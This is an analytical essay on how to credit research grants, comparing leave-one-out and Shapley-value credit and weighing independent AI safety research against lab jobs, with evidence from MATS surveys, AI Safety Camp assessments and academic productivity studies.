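A contributor's leave-one-out value is the total result minus what others would have achieved without that contributor. This is what people in effective altruism usually mean by "counterfactual impact".

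The Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, divides the total instead. Imagine that the contributors join one at a time and each gets credit for whatever their arrival adds. Someone's Shapley value is their average credit over every order in which the contributors could have joined. For contributor i, the formula is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

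where n is the number of contributors and v(S) is what a group S would produce by itself. The sum runs over every group S that doesn't include i. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i, and the second is what i adds to them.

In an example with invented numbers, a researcher R would produce 2 units of research alone, 6 with a grant G, 8 with a lab L, and 10 with both. Without R, the grant and the lab would produce none. The three contributors can join in six orders.

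| Order of joining | R adds | G adds | L adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| R, G, L | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| R, L, G | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| G, R, L | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| G, L, R | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| L, R, G | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| L, G, R | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **6.33** | **1.33** | **2.33** |

The Shapley values add up to 10, the total output. The leave-one-out values are 10 for R (10 − 0), 2 for the grant (10 − 8) and 4 for the lab (10 − 6). They add up to 16, which is 6 units more than the total output.

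The grant's leave-one-out value of 2 is correct only if the lab would have hired R anyway. It then equals Y(I) − Y(E), the advantage of starting out as an independent over starting in a job. *The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert* warns against assuming that everyone else would have behaved the same way. If the lab hired R only because of work that the grant paid for, then without the grant R would also have had no job and would have produced Y(0) = 2. In that case, the grant's leave-one-out value is Y(I) − Y(0) = 8.

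| | Leave-one-out, lab hires R anyway | Shapley, lab hires R anyway | Leave-one-out, lab needs to see the grant work | Shapley, lab needs to see the grant work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 10 | 6.33 | 10 | 5.33 |
| G | 2 | 1.33 | 8 | 3.33 |
| L | 4 | 2.33 | 4 | 1.33 |
| Total | 16 | 10 | 22 | 10 |

The grant's credit depends more on whether the lab would have hired R anyway than on the choice of formula. The hiring assumption changes the grant's leave-one-out value by a factor of 4 and its Shapley value by a factor of 2.5, while switching formulas changes the grant's credit by at most a factor of 2.4.

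Other funders can react too. Suppose a second funder would have paid for R if the first had refused. The first funder's money then made no difference to R, but it freed the second funder's money for something else. The first funder's leave-one-out value is the value of whatever the second funder supported instead. Linch and calebp thought LTFF's successes would quite probably have found other funding, so this may be common.

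### The case for Shapley values

In *Shapley values*, Nuño Sempere (2019) argued that effective altruists should stop maximising leave-one-out value, though he described his own enthusiasm as "on the verge of partisanship". He evaluated LTFF's early grants two years later.

In one of his examples, Alice and Bob each have $1,000. They can jointly fund a project that needs both donations and produces 15 units of benefit, or each can fund a separate project that produces 10. If Alice expects Bob to join, her leave-one-out value is 15 for the joint project and 10 for a separate one. Bob reasons the same way, so they choose the joint project and produce 15 units instead of the 20 they would have produced separately. With Shapley values, each would get 7.5 for the joint project and 10 for a separate one, so they would choose the separate projects.

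Leave-one-out values can also be too small. Newton and Leibniz invented calculus independently, so removing either would have changed little, and each gets roughly zero. The Shapley value gives each of them half. Cunningham's team and Anthropic published their sparse autoencoder papers 19 days apart, and it would be strange to conclude that neither team deserves any credit. (The papers were not perfect substitutes, so their leave-one-out values were probably above zero.)

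Sempere's method also applies to hiring, where a lab could often have replaced the person it chose. He imagines an organisation with seven equally good applicants for one job and gives the organisation 85.71% of the credit. The correct figure is 87.5%, because the organisation adds value unless it is the first of the eight parties to join. He was right that most of the credit goes to whoever created the job, though this depends on the applicants having nothing else useful to do.

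### When other people have already decided

A Shapley value can mislead a funder choosing its next grant, because the funder needs to know what that grant will add. Suppose Bob has already paid for a joint project and can't get his money back. Alice can now add 15 by joining him or 10 by going her own way. If she still counts only half of the joint project as hers, she will go her own way and add 5 less. The philosopher Derek Parfit had criticised the "share of the total" view, a simpler way of splitting credit, on the same grounds.

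Defenders of Shapley values can reply that Bob no longer has a decision to make, so Alice should treat his donation as part of her circumstances. She is then the only contributor, and her Shapley value is the full 15. This gives the right answer, but only because the Shapley value of a single contributor equals the leave-one-out value.

A better reply is that few decisions in grantmaking are fixed. Large funders make grants every year and watch what others do. If one funder always waits to see which projects are nearly complete, then funds one and claims full credit for it, the others may learn to wait too. That is a good reason for funders to talk to each other, but it doesn't show that they should calculate Shapley values.

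Sempere also offers an informal proof that if everyone maximises Shapley value per dollar, they will collectively get the most for their money. The result doesn't hold for every way of using the values. For example, suppose three funders can each back a separate attempt at a research problem. Each attempt costs 2 and has a 50% chance of success, and a solution is worth 8 however many attempts succeed. Three attempts have an expected benefit of 7, so each funder's share is 2.33, which is more than the cost, and all three might go ahead. But two attempts already have an expected benefit of 6, so the third adds 1 and costs 2. The funders would do better to agree that one of them will stay out, and they could work that out without dividing any credit.

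### Numbers nobody has

Sempere built an online calculator for Shapley values, but finding the inputs is harder than doing the arithmetic. Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, point out that the calculation requires knowing what various hypothetical groups would have produced. In their example, two farmers can move a heavy rock together but not alone. Giving each farmer half the credit is easy because everyone knows the job takes two people. It is harder to divide credit for a campaign to end a harmful custom, which may succeed only once enough people have joined, because nobody knows in advance how many that is.

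Côté and Steuwer were writing about global poverty and social change, but research has the same problem. In the example of R, G and L, an evaluator would observe only the total of 10. Calculating the grant's leave-one-out value also requires knowing what R would have produced with the lab but without the grant. Calculating its Shapley value requires two more unobserved numbers, the output of R alone and of R with only the grant. If R alone could have produced anything from 0 to 6, the grant's Shapley value could be anywhere from 0.67 to 1.67, even with the other numbers known exactly. Ten contributors can form 1,024 groups, counting the empty one.

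Leave-one-out values also rest on guesses, and a rough share may be better than a precise claim to all the credit. But estimating shares requires more guesses, which is a drawback, especially if the party making them benefits from the result.

### Who belongs on the list

The Shapley value also depends on who counts as a separate contributor. Suppose a donor provided the money for the grant and a fund chose R, and neither would have been any use without the other. If the two are counted separately, each gets 0.83, so the grant's side gets 1.67 instead of 1.33. R's share falls from 6.33 to 5.83 and the lab's rises from 2.33 to 2.5, even though nobody has done anything differently.

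In Sempere's own example, a government vaccinates 3 million people, and a charity raises the number by 500,000 by sending reminders. The charity's Shapley value is 250,000 vaccinations if the government counts as one contributor, but only about 45,000 if it counts as ten agencies that are all necessary. Counting the agencies separately raises the charity's cost per vaccination from about $0.40 to $2.20. Sempere noted that the charity still looked far more cost-effective than the government, which spent $17 or $18 per vaccination.

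So inaccurate numbers can still produce the correct ranking when the gap is this large, but few alignment funders would differ by that much. A fund that works with many partners could look several times worse than an equally useful one that works with few, only because the credit is split among more contributors.

One way to limit the list of contributors is to include only people who share the goal and whose decisions could have gone differently. That would exclude the inventor of the computer and probably the researcher's primary school. People could still argue about mentors, co-authors and people who wrote useful posts on LessWrong.

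### Choosing a measure

Shares that add up to 100% make sense for praise, and the Shapley value is a reasonable model for them. Two teams that made the same discovery both deserve recognition, even if either could have made it alone. The shares don't need to be precise, and an honest account of who did what is usually more informative than a percentage.

A report to donors should give the leave-one-out value, name the other parties that were necessary and warn readers not to add the parties' claims together. In the discussion of Joey's post, someone from 80,000 Hours said that it rarely claimed more than 30% of the impact of a career change and usually credited itself with bringing the change forward by six months to four years. Another participant, apparently from the charity adviser Founders Pledge, had asked organisations how much credit they deserved for a policy change and got answers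 such as "40%", which were hard to interpret. The participant got better results by asking when the change would have happened without them.

Training programmes could ask the same question. In the discussion of *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, Ryan Kidd reported that 78% of respondents to a MATS survey said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. That figure combines people who were fairly sure with people who couldn't rule it out. MATS also asked about timing, and 10% of alumni said the programme had brought publication forward by more than six months, while 14% said one to six months. Those answers are still guesses, but they are more useful to a donor.

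A funder deciding what to fund next should estimate what its money will add, given how others are likely to respond. A participant in the discussion of Joey's post described a case in which one charity spends $6 on research, another spends $6 on promoting it, and together they raise $10. If the research will happen anyway, a donor should pay for the promotion, because that $6 raises $10. If the researchers will go ahead only when someone promises to promote their work, the donor's $6 leads to $12 of spending that raises $10, a net loss of $2. A donor large enough to fund both should compare the combined cost with the combined result.

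An alignment funder faces the equivalent question of what its grant will cause others to spend. If a training programme has already accepted a researcher, a small grant that lets them attend could be an excellent use of money. But if the programme is expanding because it expects grants for its graduates, the funder should also count part of the programme's costs.

### Paying for credit afterwards

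Retroactive funders pay for work after seeing the results, so they don't have to predict which researchers will succeed. This is useful if early judgements of talent are as unreliable as Chan's exercise suggests. But a payment can't change finished work, so it helps only if people expect such payments and do more or better work because of them.

Most independent researchers also can't wait several years to be paid. Impact certificates are meant to solve this by turning credit into something people can sell. A researcher might sell half of the certificate for a project to an investor, live on the money while doing the work, and share the proceeds if a retroactive funder later buys the certificate. The investor takes over the job of spotting talent, and loses money if they choose badly.

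Certificates can prevent one kind of double counting, because two funders can't both own the same half of a project. But they don't determine how much each contributor deserves. If R develops an idea on a grant and finishes it at a lab, then R, the original funder and the lab have to agree on who may sell what, and the split will partly depend on who bargains best. The final buyer still has to judge how much of the result would have happened anyway. If a lab was about to hire a researcher, a buyer who pays for that researcher's whole career would make the same mistake as a donor who credits the grant with all 10 units.

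Paying only for success creates a further problem when research can do harm. An investor loses at most the purchase price, however much damage the project does, so investors may favour risky projects that a careful grantmaker would refuse. Retroactive funders could pay only for projects that were a good idea given what people knew at the time, but they would then have to make much the same judgement as an ordinary grantmaker.

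## What the same researchers would have produced if employed from the start

Any division of credit for a research career depends on a guess about what the researcher would have done without the grant. People who doubt the value of independent work usually assume the alternative was a job, so they compare Y(I), the output of a researcher who starts on a grant, with Y(E), the output of the same researcher if employed from the start. That comparison is fair only if someone would have hired the researcher.

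### Was there a job to take?

Funders rarely publish what job offers their grantees had, so the best evidence comes from the hiring market. In winter 2023–24, MATS accepted 15% of its 429 applicants and asked the new fellows what they would most likely have done otherwise. The most common answers were independent alignment research without a mentor (24%) and non-alignment work at a technology company (21%). Another 13% would have done alignment research with a mentor, and 13% would have taken classes. One fellow mentioned a research engineering job at a lab but acknowledged that this might not have been realistic.

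At the end of the programme, mentors thought that 41% of the 56 fellows they assessed could get an offer from a lab's safety team within a year. Safety organisations might have hired some of the others. The fellows had passed a demanding selection process and had just spent months working with a senior researcher, so most people who apply for a personal grant probably have a smaller chance of going straight to a lab.

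*Talent needs of technical AI safety teams*, which MATS published in May 2024 after 31 interviews, reports that labs had a backlog of experiments and wanted experienced people to run them. Even organisations with fewer than ten staff wanted hires with some experience.

The late-2025 interviews by MATS Research, the organisation behind the programme, give little reason to think that beginners can get hired more easily now. Labs were mostly using their own engineers to build safety methods into products. Some large organisations could have absorbed more people but couldn't get approval for new posts. Interviewees also expected to need fewer junior people for technical work within two to five years, as AI takes over more of it. These are impressions from 23 conversations, but they agree with the earlier ones.

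Grantees also differ a lot in their chances of getting a job. Neel Nanda had already worked at Anthropic when he did his independent research on grokking, so Y(E) is a realistic comparison for him. *I'm leaving AI alignment* was written by someone who knew of no organisation that would hire him remotely, which makes the comparison unrealistic in his case. A funder could find out how realistic it is for its applicants by asking what job offers they have, and could publish the totals without naming anyone.

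### What a job changes

Mentoring is probably the biggest difference. In the winter 2023–24 MATS programme, 38% of fellows named mentorship as the most valuable part. In MATS's 2024 alumni survey, one respondent called being an independent researcher "incredibly grueling and lonesome".

However, 95% of the mentors that winter said that supervising another fellow would have taken time from their own projects. A lab that hires a beginner similarly loses some of its supervisors' research time, and an evaluator who counts only the beginner's papers will miss that loss.

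A job also provides computing power and, at a lab, access to the company's commercial models. MATS Research describes one kind of work that requires this access, which is making a commercial model less harmful without making it worse at coding, following instructions or getting facts right. Only the lab's staff can test all of that together, so even a talented researcher on a personal grant couldn't do this work. Access matters much less for projects like Nanda's, which ran in a free online notebook.

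In return, employees give up some choice over what to work on. Organisations that spoke to MATS Research mostly wanted people who could quickly run experiments within an existing research agenda. MATS Research suggests that people who start new agendas may be worth more to the field. Most of the technical organisations expected these people to become more valuable within two years.

This freedom helps if the researcher would choose better problems than a manager would, and most beginners presumably wouldn't. Wentworth argues that alignment needs people who aren't committed to the strategies of its senior figures. His argument is strongest for researchers who already have good judgement, whom labs are also keenest to hire. Still, some organisations told MATS Research that three-month fellowships are too short to distinguish people who can work independently from people who do well under close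 supervision. A year on a personal grant would show both employers and the researcher whether the researcher can work independently.

Independent researchers can usually publish whatever they like, while a lab may keep its employees' work secret. There is little direct evidence on how much alignment research labs hold back, but a study by Miserocchi and colleagues suggests that AI researchers in general publish much less after joining a top technology firm. If we count only public research, researchers' years at labs will look less productive than they are. A secret result can still make the lab's own models safer, but researchers elsewhere can't build on it.

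The evidence on how quickly people learn is weak. After the winter programme, the average fellow reported gains, on a ten-point scale, of 1.5 points in technical depth and 1.4 in research taste, the ability to pick promising questions. These are self-assessments, and nobody collected the same ratings from people who spent those months in a job or working alone. One alumnus thought they would plausibly have improved more as an engineer by staying in their machine-learning job, where the technical problems were harder. Labs want experienced engineers, so time spent outside alignment can also be useful preparation.

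### Five years on three paths

An example with invented numbers shows how much the credit for independent work depends on what the researcher would otherwise have done. Suppose a researcher produces 1 unit of research a year while independent and 2 a year at a lab. If a lab hires them with no research experience, they produce only 1 unit in their first year. The totals below cover only five years.

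| Path | How the researcher spends the five years | Total output |
|---|---|---|
| I | 1.5 years independent, then 3.5 years at a lab | 1.5 + 7 = 8.5 |
| E | 5 years at a lab, with a slower first year | 1 + 8 = 9 |
| 0 | 2.5 years in unrelated work, then 2.5 years at a lab | 0 + 5 = 5 |

(Path 0 has no slow first year at the lab, on the assumption that the unrelated work taught the researcher something useful. With a slow year, it would give 4.)

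If the lab job was certain, the grant reduced research output by 0.5 units. It also used about $120,000 of charitable money (at the rate LTFF paid Logan Smith) to support someone whose salary the lab would have paid.

Now suppose the researcher had only a 20% chance of getting the job and would otherwise have followed Path 0. The expected output without the grant is then

0.2 × 9 + 0.8 × 5 = 5.8,

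and the grant adds 2.7. Even with a 41% chance, the share of MATS fellows who could get a lab offer according to their mentors, the grant would add about 1.9. It is the worse choice only if the chance of a job is above 87.5%.

Taking the grant instead of a guaranteed lab job loses little research because the grant lasts only 18 months. After that, the researcher works at the lab at the same speed on either path. During those 18 months, the researcher would produce 2 units of research as an employee and 1.5 independently. If training the employee also reduced a senior colleague's research by half a unit, the two paths would produce the same total.

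Lasting effects on the researcher could easily matter more. If choosing their own problems for 18 months makes someone 10% more productive at the lab afterwards, Path I gives 9.2, which is more than the certain job gives. If missing early training makes them 10% less productive, it gives 7.8. Over a 20-year career, an effect of this size would add up to far more than anything that happened during the grant.

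Path I also assumes that a lab hires the researcher when the grant ends, which is true of the grantees people talk about but not of grantees in general. Suppose that labs hire half of them and the other half leave alignment after producing 1.5 units. Average output with a grant then falls to 5, below the 5.8 expected without one. However, people in unrelated work may never reach a lab either. If only half of them do, the expected output without a grant falls to 3.8, and the grant is ahead again by 1.2. An evaluator who counts the grantees who drop out also has to count the people without grants who never reach a lab.

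### When someone else would have taken the job

The example so far counts everything the researcher does at the lab, which assumes the post would otherwise have stayed empty. Usually the lab would have hired someone else. If that person would have done 90% as well, hiring this researcher adds only a tenth of the researcher's output there.

On Path I, the researcher then adds 1.5 units while independent and 0.7 at the lab, or 2.2 in total. Path E adds 0.9 and Path 0 adds 0.5. The grant now adds more than even a guaranteed job would, because most of the lab's research would have happened anyway, while nobody else would have done the independent work. With these numbers, the grant adds more whenever the replacement would do more than 25% as well as the researcher.

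But grantees can be replaced too. Bergal and colleagues report that between January 2022 and April 2023, LTFF turned down half of the applications that it didn't reject at the outset. If a fund with a fixed budget rejects one researcher, it can support the next on its list. If that person would have done 90% as well, only 0.15 of the 1.5 independent units count.

| What counts | Path I | Path E | Path 0 |
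|---|---|---|---|
| All of the researcher's output | 8.5 | 9 | 5 |
| The improvement on the next candidate for the lab job | 2.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| The improvement on the next candidate for both the job and the grant | 0.85 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

Every number in the last row is a tenth of the one in the first, so the certain job is slightly ahead again. Replacement is therefore an argument for grants only if grantees are harder to replace than lab employees.

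There is no good evidence on how easily these researchers could be replaced. The organisations that spoke to MATS Research were short of senior people who could set a direction and supervise others. A lab that can't find such a person may leave the post empty, in which case the hire adds everything they produce, plus some of the work of the juniors they supervise. Junior posts attract many more candidates, so the next one is probably almost as good. The same seems to be true of places for beginners outside labs. MATS described the applicants it narrowly rejected as "generally quite talented".

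The 90% figure also describes what a lab could expect before hiring anyone. If successes are rare and hard to predict, two candidates can look equally promising even though only one will make a major discovery. After the discovery, it would be wrong to assume that the other candidate would have made 90% of it. A funder should therefore use the expected quality of the replacement when choosing grantees, but an evaluator looking back at a famous success should assume a much larger difference between the researcher and the replacement.

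If the person who misses out on the lab job does independent research worth 1 unit a year, each full-speed year that our researcher spends at the lab adds 1.2 units instead of 0.2. Path I then adds 5.7 units and Path E adds 5.9. The totals are almost equal because the two people have more or less swapped places. In a field where rejected candidates keep doing useful research, replacement matters much less than the 90% figure suggests.

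### What alumni think they would have done

Evaluators can also ask people what would have happened otherwise. When MATS did this, 78% of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" depended on the programme. Pooling the two answers makes the figure almost impossible to interpret. Suppose "possibly" means a 20% chance and "probably" means 70%. Then about 16% of the publications would have depended on MATS if all of the 78% had answered "possibly", and about 55% if all had answered "probably". MATS could narrow this range considerably by reporting the two answers separately.

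It is also unclear whom the 78% covers. Only 68% of respondents had published any alignment research, so MATS presumably counted just those people, or about 49 of the 72.

Respondents could also give several answers, even ones that are hard to reconcile. One respondent who had organised two conferences answered that probably neither would have happened without MATS, that MATS had sped them up by less than six months, and that it had sped them up by more than six months. The respondent may have had a different conference in mind for each answer, but nobody could turn these answers into an estimate.

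Some alumni estimated how much sooner they had published because of MATS, which at least gives an evaluator a number to work with. In the five-year example, reaching a lab six months earlier is worth 1 unit. But publishing one paper six months earlier doesn't necessarily move the author's whole career forward by six months, so most of these gains are probably smaller than 1 unit.

One respondent claimed that Apollo Research would not exist without MATS. Even if that is true, its founders would have done something else, possibly at a lab, and we have to subtract the value of that work from Apollo's to work out how much credit MATS deserves. The Timaeus founder estimated that MATS gave the team a head start of more than a year, which is easier to use. MATS would then deserve credit for about a year of the team's work, minus whatever the team's members would otherwise have done in that year.

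These answers compare attending MATS with not attending it, rather than independent work with a job. For the 24% of winter fellows who would otherwise have worked alone, the effect of MATS is the advantage of a mentored programme over independent work. If MATS published this group's results separately, they would be more relevant to the independent model than any of its overall figures. They would still be guesses by people with no experience of the alternative, so comparing fellows with similar applicants who were turned down would provide much better evidence.

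### Does a better workplace make people more productive?

Academics change jobs often and publish most of what they do, so researchers have been able to study how much an employer affects output. *Productivity, prominence, and the effects of academic environment* (Way, Morgan and colleagues, 2019) examined 2,453 computer scientists who joined university departments in the United States and Canada. It paired people who had trained at similarly prestigious universities and published about as much before being hired, but whose first jobs differed in prestige.

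In 194 pairs, the person with the more prestigious job published an average of 5.1 more papers than the other over the next five years. In a separate comparison of 359 pairs with similar jobs but different training, the person from the more prestigious university published no more than the other. So how much people published seemed to depend on where they worked rather than where they had trained.

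Pairs varied a lot around the average. The person with the better job published more in only 57% of them, not far above the 50% expected by chance. Way and colleagues also couldn't see everything that hiring committees saw. A strong letter of recommendation might predict both a better job and more papers, just as a good reference might predict both an LTFF grant and later success.

In *Labor advantages drive the greater productivity of faculty at elite universities*, Zhang, Wapman and colleagues (2022) studied 78,802 academics at 262 American universities. They concluded that in fields where professors lead research groups and publish with their members, professors at prestigious universities published more mainly because they had more funded students and postdocs. In these fields, the most prestigious tenth of universities had on average 4.2 times as many funded researchers per professor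 as the least prestigious tenth.

To check whether the workplace was the cause, the team followed 778 professors who changed universities. Three to four years after the move, those who had moved to universities with more funded junior researchers had about 0.9 more group members than similar professors who had moved to universities with fewer. This is decent evidence that a workplace affects the size of a professor's group, but the comparison didn't measure whether the movers published more.

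The junior members of these groups were hardly more productive at prestigious universities. Moving up a tenth of the prestige ranking was associated with an extra 0.0075 papers a year, or one extra paper every 133 years. A new hire at a lab is usually more like a group member than like the professor, so we shouldn't expect them to get the professor's advantage. But even the juniors at the least prestigious universities had a supervisor and colleagues, which most independent researchers lack, so the study can't show how much difference having a group makes.

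AI may be changing who benefits from this advantage. Some lab teams told MATS Research that they were moving towards AI agents that build whole software features on their own. If agents can do the work of graduate students, even a junior researcher at a lab could have the equivalent of a large research group, and so could an independent researcher whose grant covered enough computing power.

The choice of measure also matters. *Untangling the network effects of productivity and prominence among scientists* reports that over their first 15 years, researchers at elite institutions published 8.5% more papers than others but received 62% more citations. These figures don't adjust for the researchers' co-authors, who may account for some of the gap. If labs are like elite institutions in this respect, an evaluator who counts citations will see a much larger benefit from a lab job than one who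 counts papers.

### Professors who moved

*Faculty mobility reallocates research capacity within persistent institutional hierarchies* (Yan and Ni, 2026) found much less benefit from a better workplace. It followed 11,535 American academics who changed universities between 2011 and 2020. Compared with colleagues who stayed, movers published 1.2 to 1.8 more papers a year after the move than just before it, but their output had already been rising.

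Yan and Ni then matched 6,837 of the movers with three non-movers each, from the same department and rank, who had finished their PhDs at about the same time and had been publishing at a similar rate. The difference almost vanished, with movers publishing about 0.6% less than the matched group and receiving about 3% more citations. The main change was that the share of movers' co-authors who were new rose by about two percentage points.

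The near-zero average includes moves to less prestigious universities, so gains from moving up and losses from moving down could have cancelled out. Yan and Ni therefore also compared each person's output with a projection of their earlier trend, and found no lasting gain even for people who moved up. That test may be too strict for young academics. If someone's output was rising quickly before the move, it would have to keep rising at the same pace just to show no loss, and few people can sustain that.

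The two sets of results are compatible if workplaces matter most early on. Way and colleagues studied people's first academic jobs, while Yan and Ni studied people who already had academic jobs. Yan and Ni warn that their findings may not apply to earlier career stages, which is where most independent alignment researchers are. Going from a grant to a lab is also a much bigger change than going from one university to another.

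For alignment, this suggests that a beginner would probably gain more from an early job than an experienced researcher would. It also suggests being careful about crediting a lab with everything an established independent researcher does after joining, because if the person was already improving quickly, some of that improvement would have continued anywhere.

### Freedom to fail

None of these studies tests the main argument for independence, that people with more freedom attempt more original work. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) comes closer. It compares scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) with similar scientists funded mainly by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American government's main funder of medical research.

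HHMI chose scientists rather than projects. It typically appointed them for five years and renewed them at least once, and the first review was lenient about failure. Scientists who were not renewed kept their funding for another two years. A standard NIH grant lasted three to five years and paid for a specific project, and a scientist without good results might not get another.

Mario Capecchi's career shows what that can mean. In 1980 he asked the NIH to fund three projects. The reviewers thought the third, a method for altering chosen genes in mammalian cells, would almost certainly fail. The NIH gave him the grant but advised him to drop that project. He put nearly all his effort into it anyway, knowing that he would lose his funding if it failed, and shared a Nobel Prize for the work in 2007. (People tell this story because the gamble paid off, so it says nothing about how often such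 gambles do.)

The economists compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of early-career prizes. They gave more weight to prizewinners who resembled the HHMI scientists in their earlier publications, funding and other characteristics. By their preferred estimates, HHMI's support led to 39% more papers and 96% more papers among the most-cited 1%. It also led to 35% more flops, meaning papers with a lower citation ranking than anything the scientist had published before the appointment.

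We would expect both more hits and more flops if the scientists were taking bigger risks. If HHMI had merely picked people who were about to do their best work, those people should have had fewer flops. But HHMI scientists also had larger budgets, which could explain some of the extra hits and flops. The economists had no data on people who narrowly missed an appointment, so they couldn't rule out that HHMI's judges had seen something in the winners that wasn't in the records.

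This is the best evidence for giving researchers freedom, and it matters most to funders like LTFF that depend on rare, large successes. The five-year example counts only average output. If freedom nearly doubles the number of exceptional results, an independent year could be worth more than a lab year even if it usually produces less.

However, HHMI's scientists had an employer, so they were not independent in the sense that LTFF's grantees were. They did not have to follow a fixed project plan, but they worked at universities and research institutes, typically led groups of 10 to 25 people, and had already shown that they could run a laboratory.

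They also had security, which most personal grants don't provide. LTFF paid Logan Smith for six months at a time and gave Adam Shimi a year. Someone who has to win a new grant every six months can choose any problem but has good reason to choose one that will produce results quickly. In that respect they are worse off than NIH grantees. A lab that gave new researchers five years to pursue their own ideas would be closer to HHMI's model than either kind of grant.

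## Studies that could measure the effect of independent grants

In 2026 Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, checked what 17 training programmes had published about their own results. None had published any comparison group, and none had set its measures of success before a cohort began. Two gave a response rate for the survey behind their figures, and one gave a full cost per outcome. She estimates that such programmes have received at least $70 million.

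Her audit covers programmes, and nobody seems to have done the same for personal grants. The closest is Nuño Sempere's follow-up of early grants from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which didn't compare grantees with rejected applicants. A 2024 report by LTFF gives outcomes for some grants, but its managers chose which ones to describe. In a forum discussion, someone else reported looking up about 18 people who had received early-career grants from LTFF and finding, in less than 20 minutes, that at least 14 were doing relevant work. To learn anything about the effect of the grants, LTFF would have to do the same search for a similar number of applicants it rejected, which would take about as long.

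In his reply to the audit, Ryan Kidd of MATS said that Coefficient Giving, a large funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, had done several detailed internal investigations of MATS and published none of them. He thought its staff might judge this kind of work better than an independent evaluator who didn't know the research. He may be right, but donors can't check whether the investigations looked at rejected applicants. After reviewing 474 applications from organisations that help people into high-impact careers, Coefficient Giving reported that the organisations monitored their outcomes in very different ways. It is considering a project to set clearer standards.

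ML4Good, which runs short AI safety bootcamps, responded to the audit by publishing an assessment it had previously used only in a funding application. The assessment gives a response rate and a full cost per outcome, and uses outcome measures that ML4Good chose before it surveyed its alumni. It has no comparison group, though ML4Good intends to include one for its next cohort.

### The AI Safety Camp assessment

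Thomas-Walters found only one programme, AI Safety Camp, that had paid for an outside assessment and published all of it. At the camp, small teams spend a few weeks on a project with a mentor. Kidd suggested that the camp paid for and published the assessment because it was struggling to raise money, and that better-funded programmes had less reason to do the same.

Arb Research, a consultancy commissioned by the camp's organisers, surveyed participants from every camp and got 24 replies, a response rate of about 10%. Because people with strong opinions are more likely to answer, Arb also looked up 101 participants from the fourth, fifth and sixth camps. Of these, 21 first published on AI or AI safety after the camp, not counting their camp project. Arb then removed people who already had research experience in AI or a related field, which left eight, or 7.9% of the 101.

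Arb concluded that 5–10% of participants plausibly become safety researchers who would not otherwise have joined the field, and put 70% confidence in that range. This is too confident, because eight successes out of 101 would give a 70% range of about 5–11% from sampling error alone, even if Arb knew that all eight had needed the camp. Arb didn't know that, and listed among its doubts that the camp attracts people who are already interested in AI safety and might have become researchers anyway.

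The survey suggests the same doubt. Four respondents thought the camp had been pivotal, while eight described it as a nudge in a direction they were already taking. If the camp made no difference to anyone who didn't reply, the rate is 4 out of 249, or 1.6%. (One of the people Arb presents as a typical researcher produced by the camp is a co-founder of Arb, which it discloses.)

Arb also roughly compared the camp with personal grants. It estimated that the camp spends $12,000 to $30,000 per new researcher, and that LTFF's grants for learning research skills averaged $53,000 a year. The camp looks cheaper even if every grant produced a researcher who would otherwise never have joined the field. But Arb points out that the camp and the grants help people at different stages, and its figure for the camp depends on the same eight people.

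### Following applicants who narrowly missed

The cheapest improvement would be for funders to compare the applicants they narrowly accepted in each round with those they narrowly rejected, looking up both groups in the same way after a fixed time. Thomas-Walters proposes checking who works full-time on AI safety 18 months after the decision, since this information is usually public.

An evaluator could compare the lowest-ranked person each MATS mentor accepted with the next person on that mentor's list. MATS already has the names needed for this. According to its *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, 63 of the people whom mentors ranked for summer 2026 went on a waiting list instead of getting an offer. Some selection bias would remain, since the mentor preferred one person to the other, but far less than in a comparison with everyone MATS turned down.

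Rejected applicants often try again, which complicates the comparison. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that 26% of applicants that summer had applied before. Mentors ranked 15.2% of them, compared with 6.2% of first-time applicants. If a programme raises each participant's chance of success by 20 percentage points, and a quarter of the near-miss applicants get in a year later, the near-miss group gains 5 points and the comparison shows an effect of only 15. Dividing 15 by the 75-percentage-point difference in attendance gives the correct 20, provided the programme helps latecomers just as much.

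Leaving such people out creates a new bias. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* (Stavropoulou and Viney, 2026) studied finalists for early-career awards from Britain's Medical Research Council. It excluded 45 people whom the council had rejected but another funder had supported. They were presumably among the best of the rejected finalists, so excluding them should make the awards look more useful. Even so, the 408 winners published no more than the 406 remaining finalists, though they raised more research money.

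A near-miss study estimates how much a grant helps applicants near the funding threshold, compared with what they would do if rejected. This estimate is close to Y(I) − Y(0) if few rejected applicants find another grant or an alignment job. The study doesn't compare independent work with employment, and it doesn't cover the strongest applicants.

### Measuring the jump at a cutoff

People just above a cutoff have slightly higher scores than people just below it, and a simple near-miss comparison ignores this. Regression discontinuity corrects for it. An evaluator plots each applicant's later success against their score, fits one line to the rejected applicants and another to the funded ones, and measures the gap between the two lines at the cutoff. As an equation,

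Y = a + b·s + c·s·D + τ·D

where Y is the outcome, s is the score minus the cutoff, and D is 1 for funded applicants and 0 for the rest. The terms with b and c describe how success rises with the score on each side. The remaining jump, τ, is the effect of the grant on someone exactly at the cutoff. This works only if nothing else changes there.

In *The Matthew effect in science funding*, the sociologists Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018) had unusually good data for measuring the effect of grants. The Dutch research council gives early-career grants of €250,000 to recent PhDs strictly in order of score. The study compared the two lowest-ranked winners in each competition with the two highest-ranked losers.

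| Later outcome | Just below the cutoff | Just above the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for a mid-career grant | 40% | 59% |
| Won a mid-career grant | 10% | 26% |
| Full professor in 2018 | 19% | 28% |

After eight years, the narrow winners had also received about €180,000 more in later funding than the narrow losers. Applicants in neighbouring ranks elsewhere in the list had no such gap, so ability is unlikely to explain it. Part of the gap arose because losers stopped applying. About a quarter of the losers who applied for a mid-career grant won one. At that success rate, around 15% of all the narrow losers would have won one if they had applied as often as the winners, instead of 10%.

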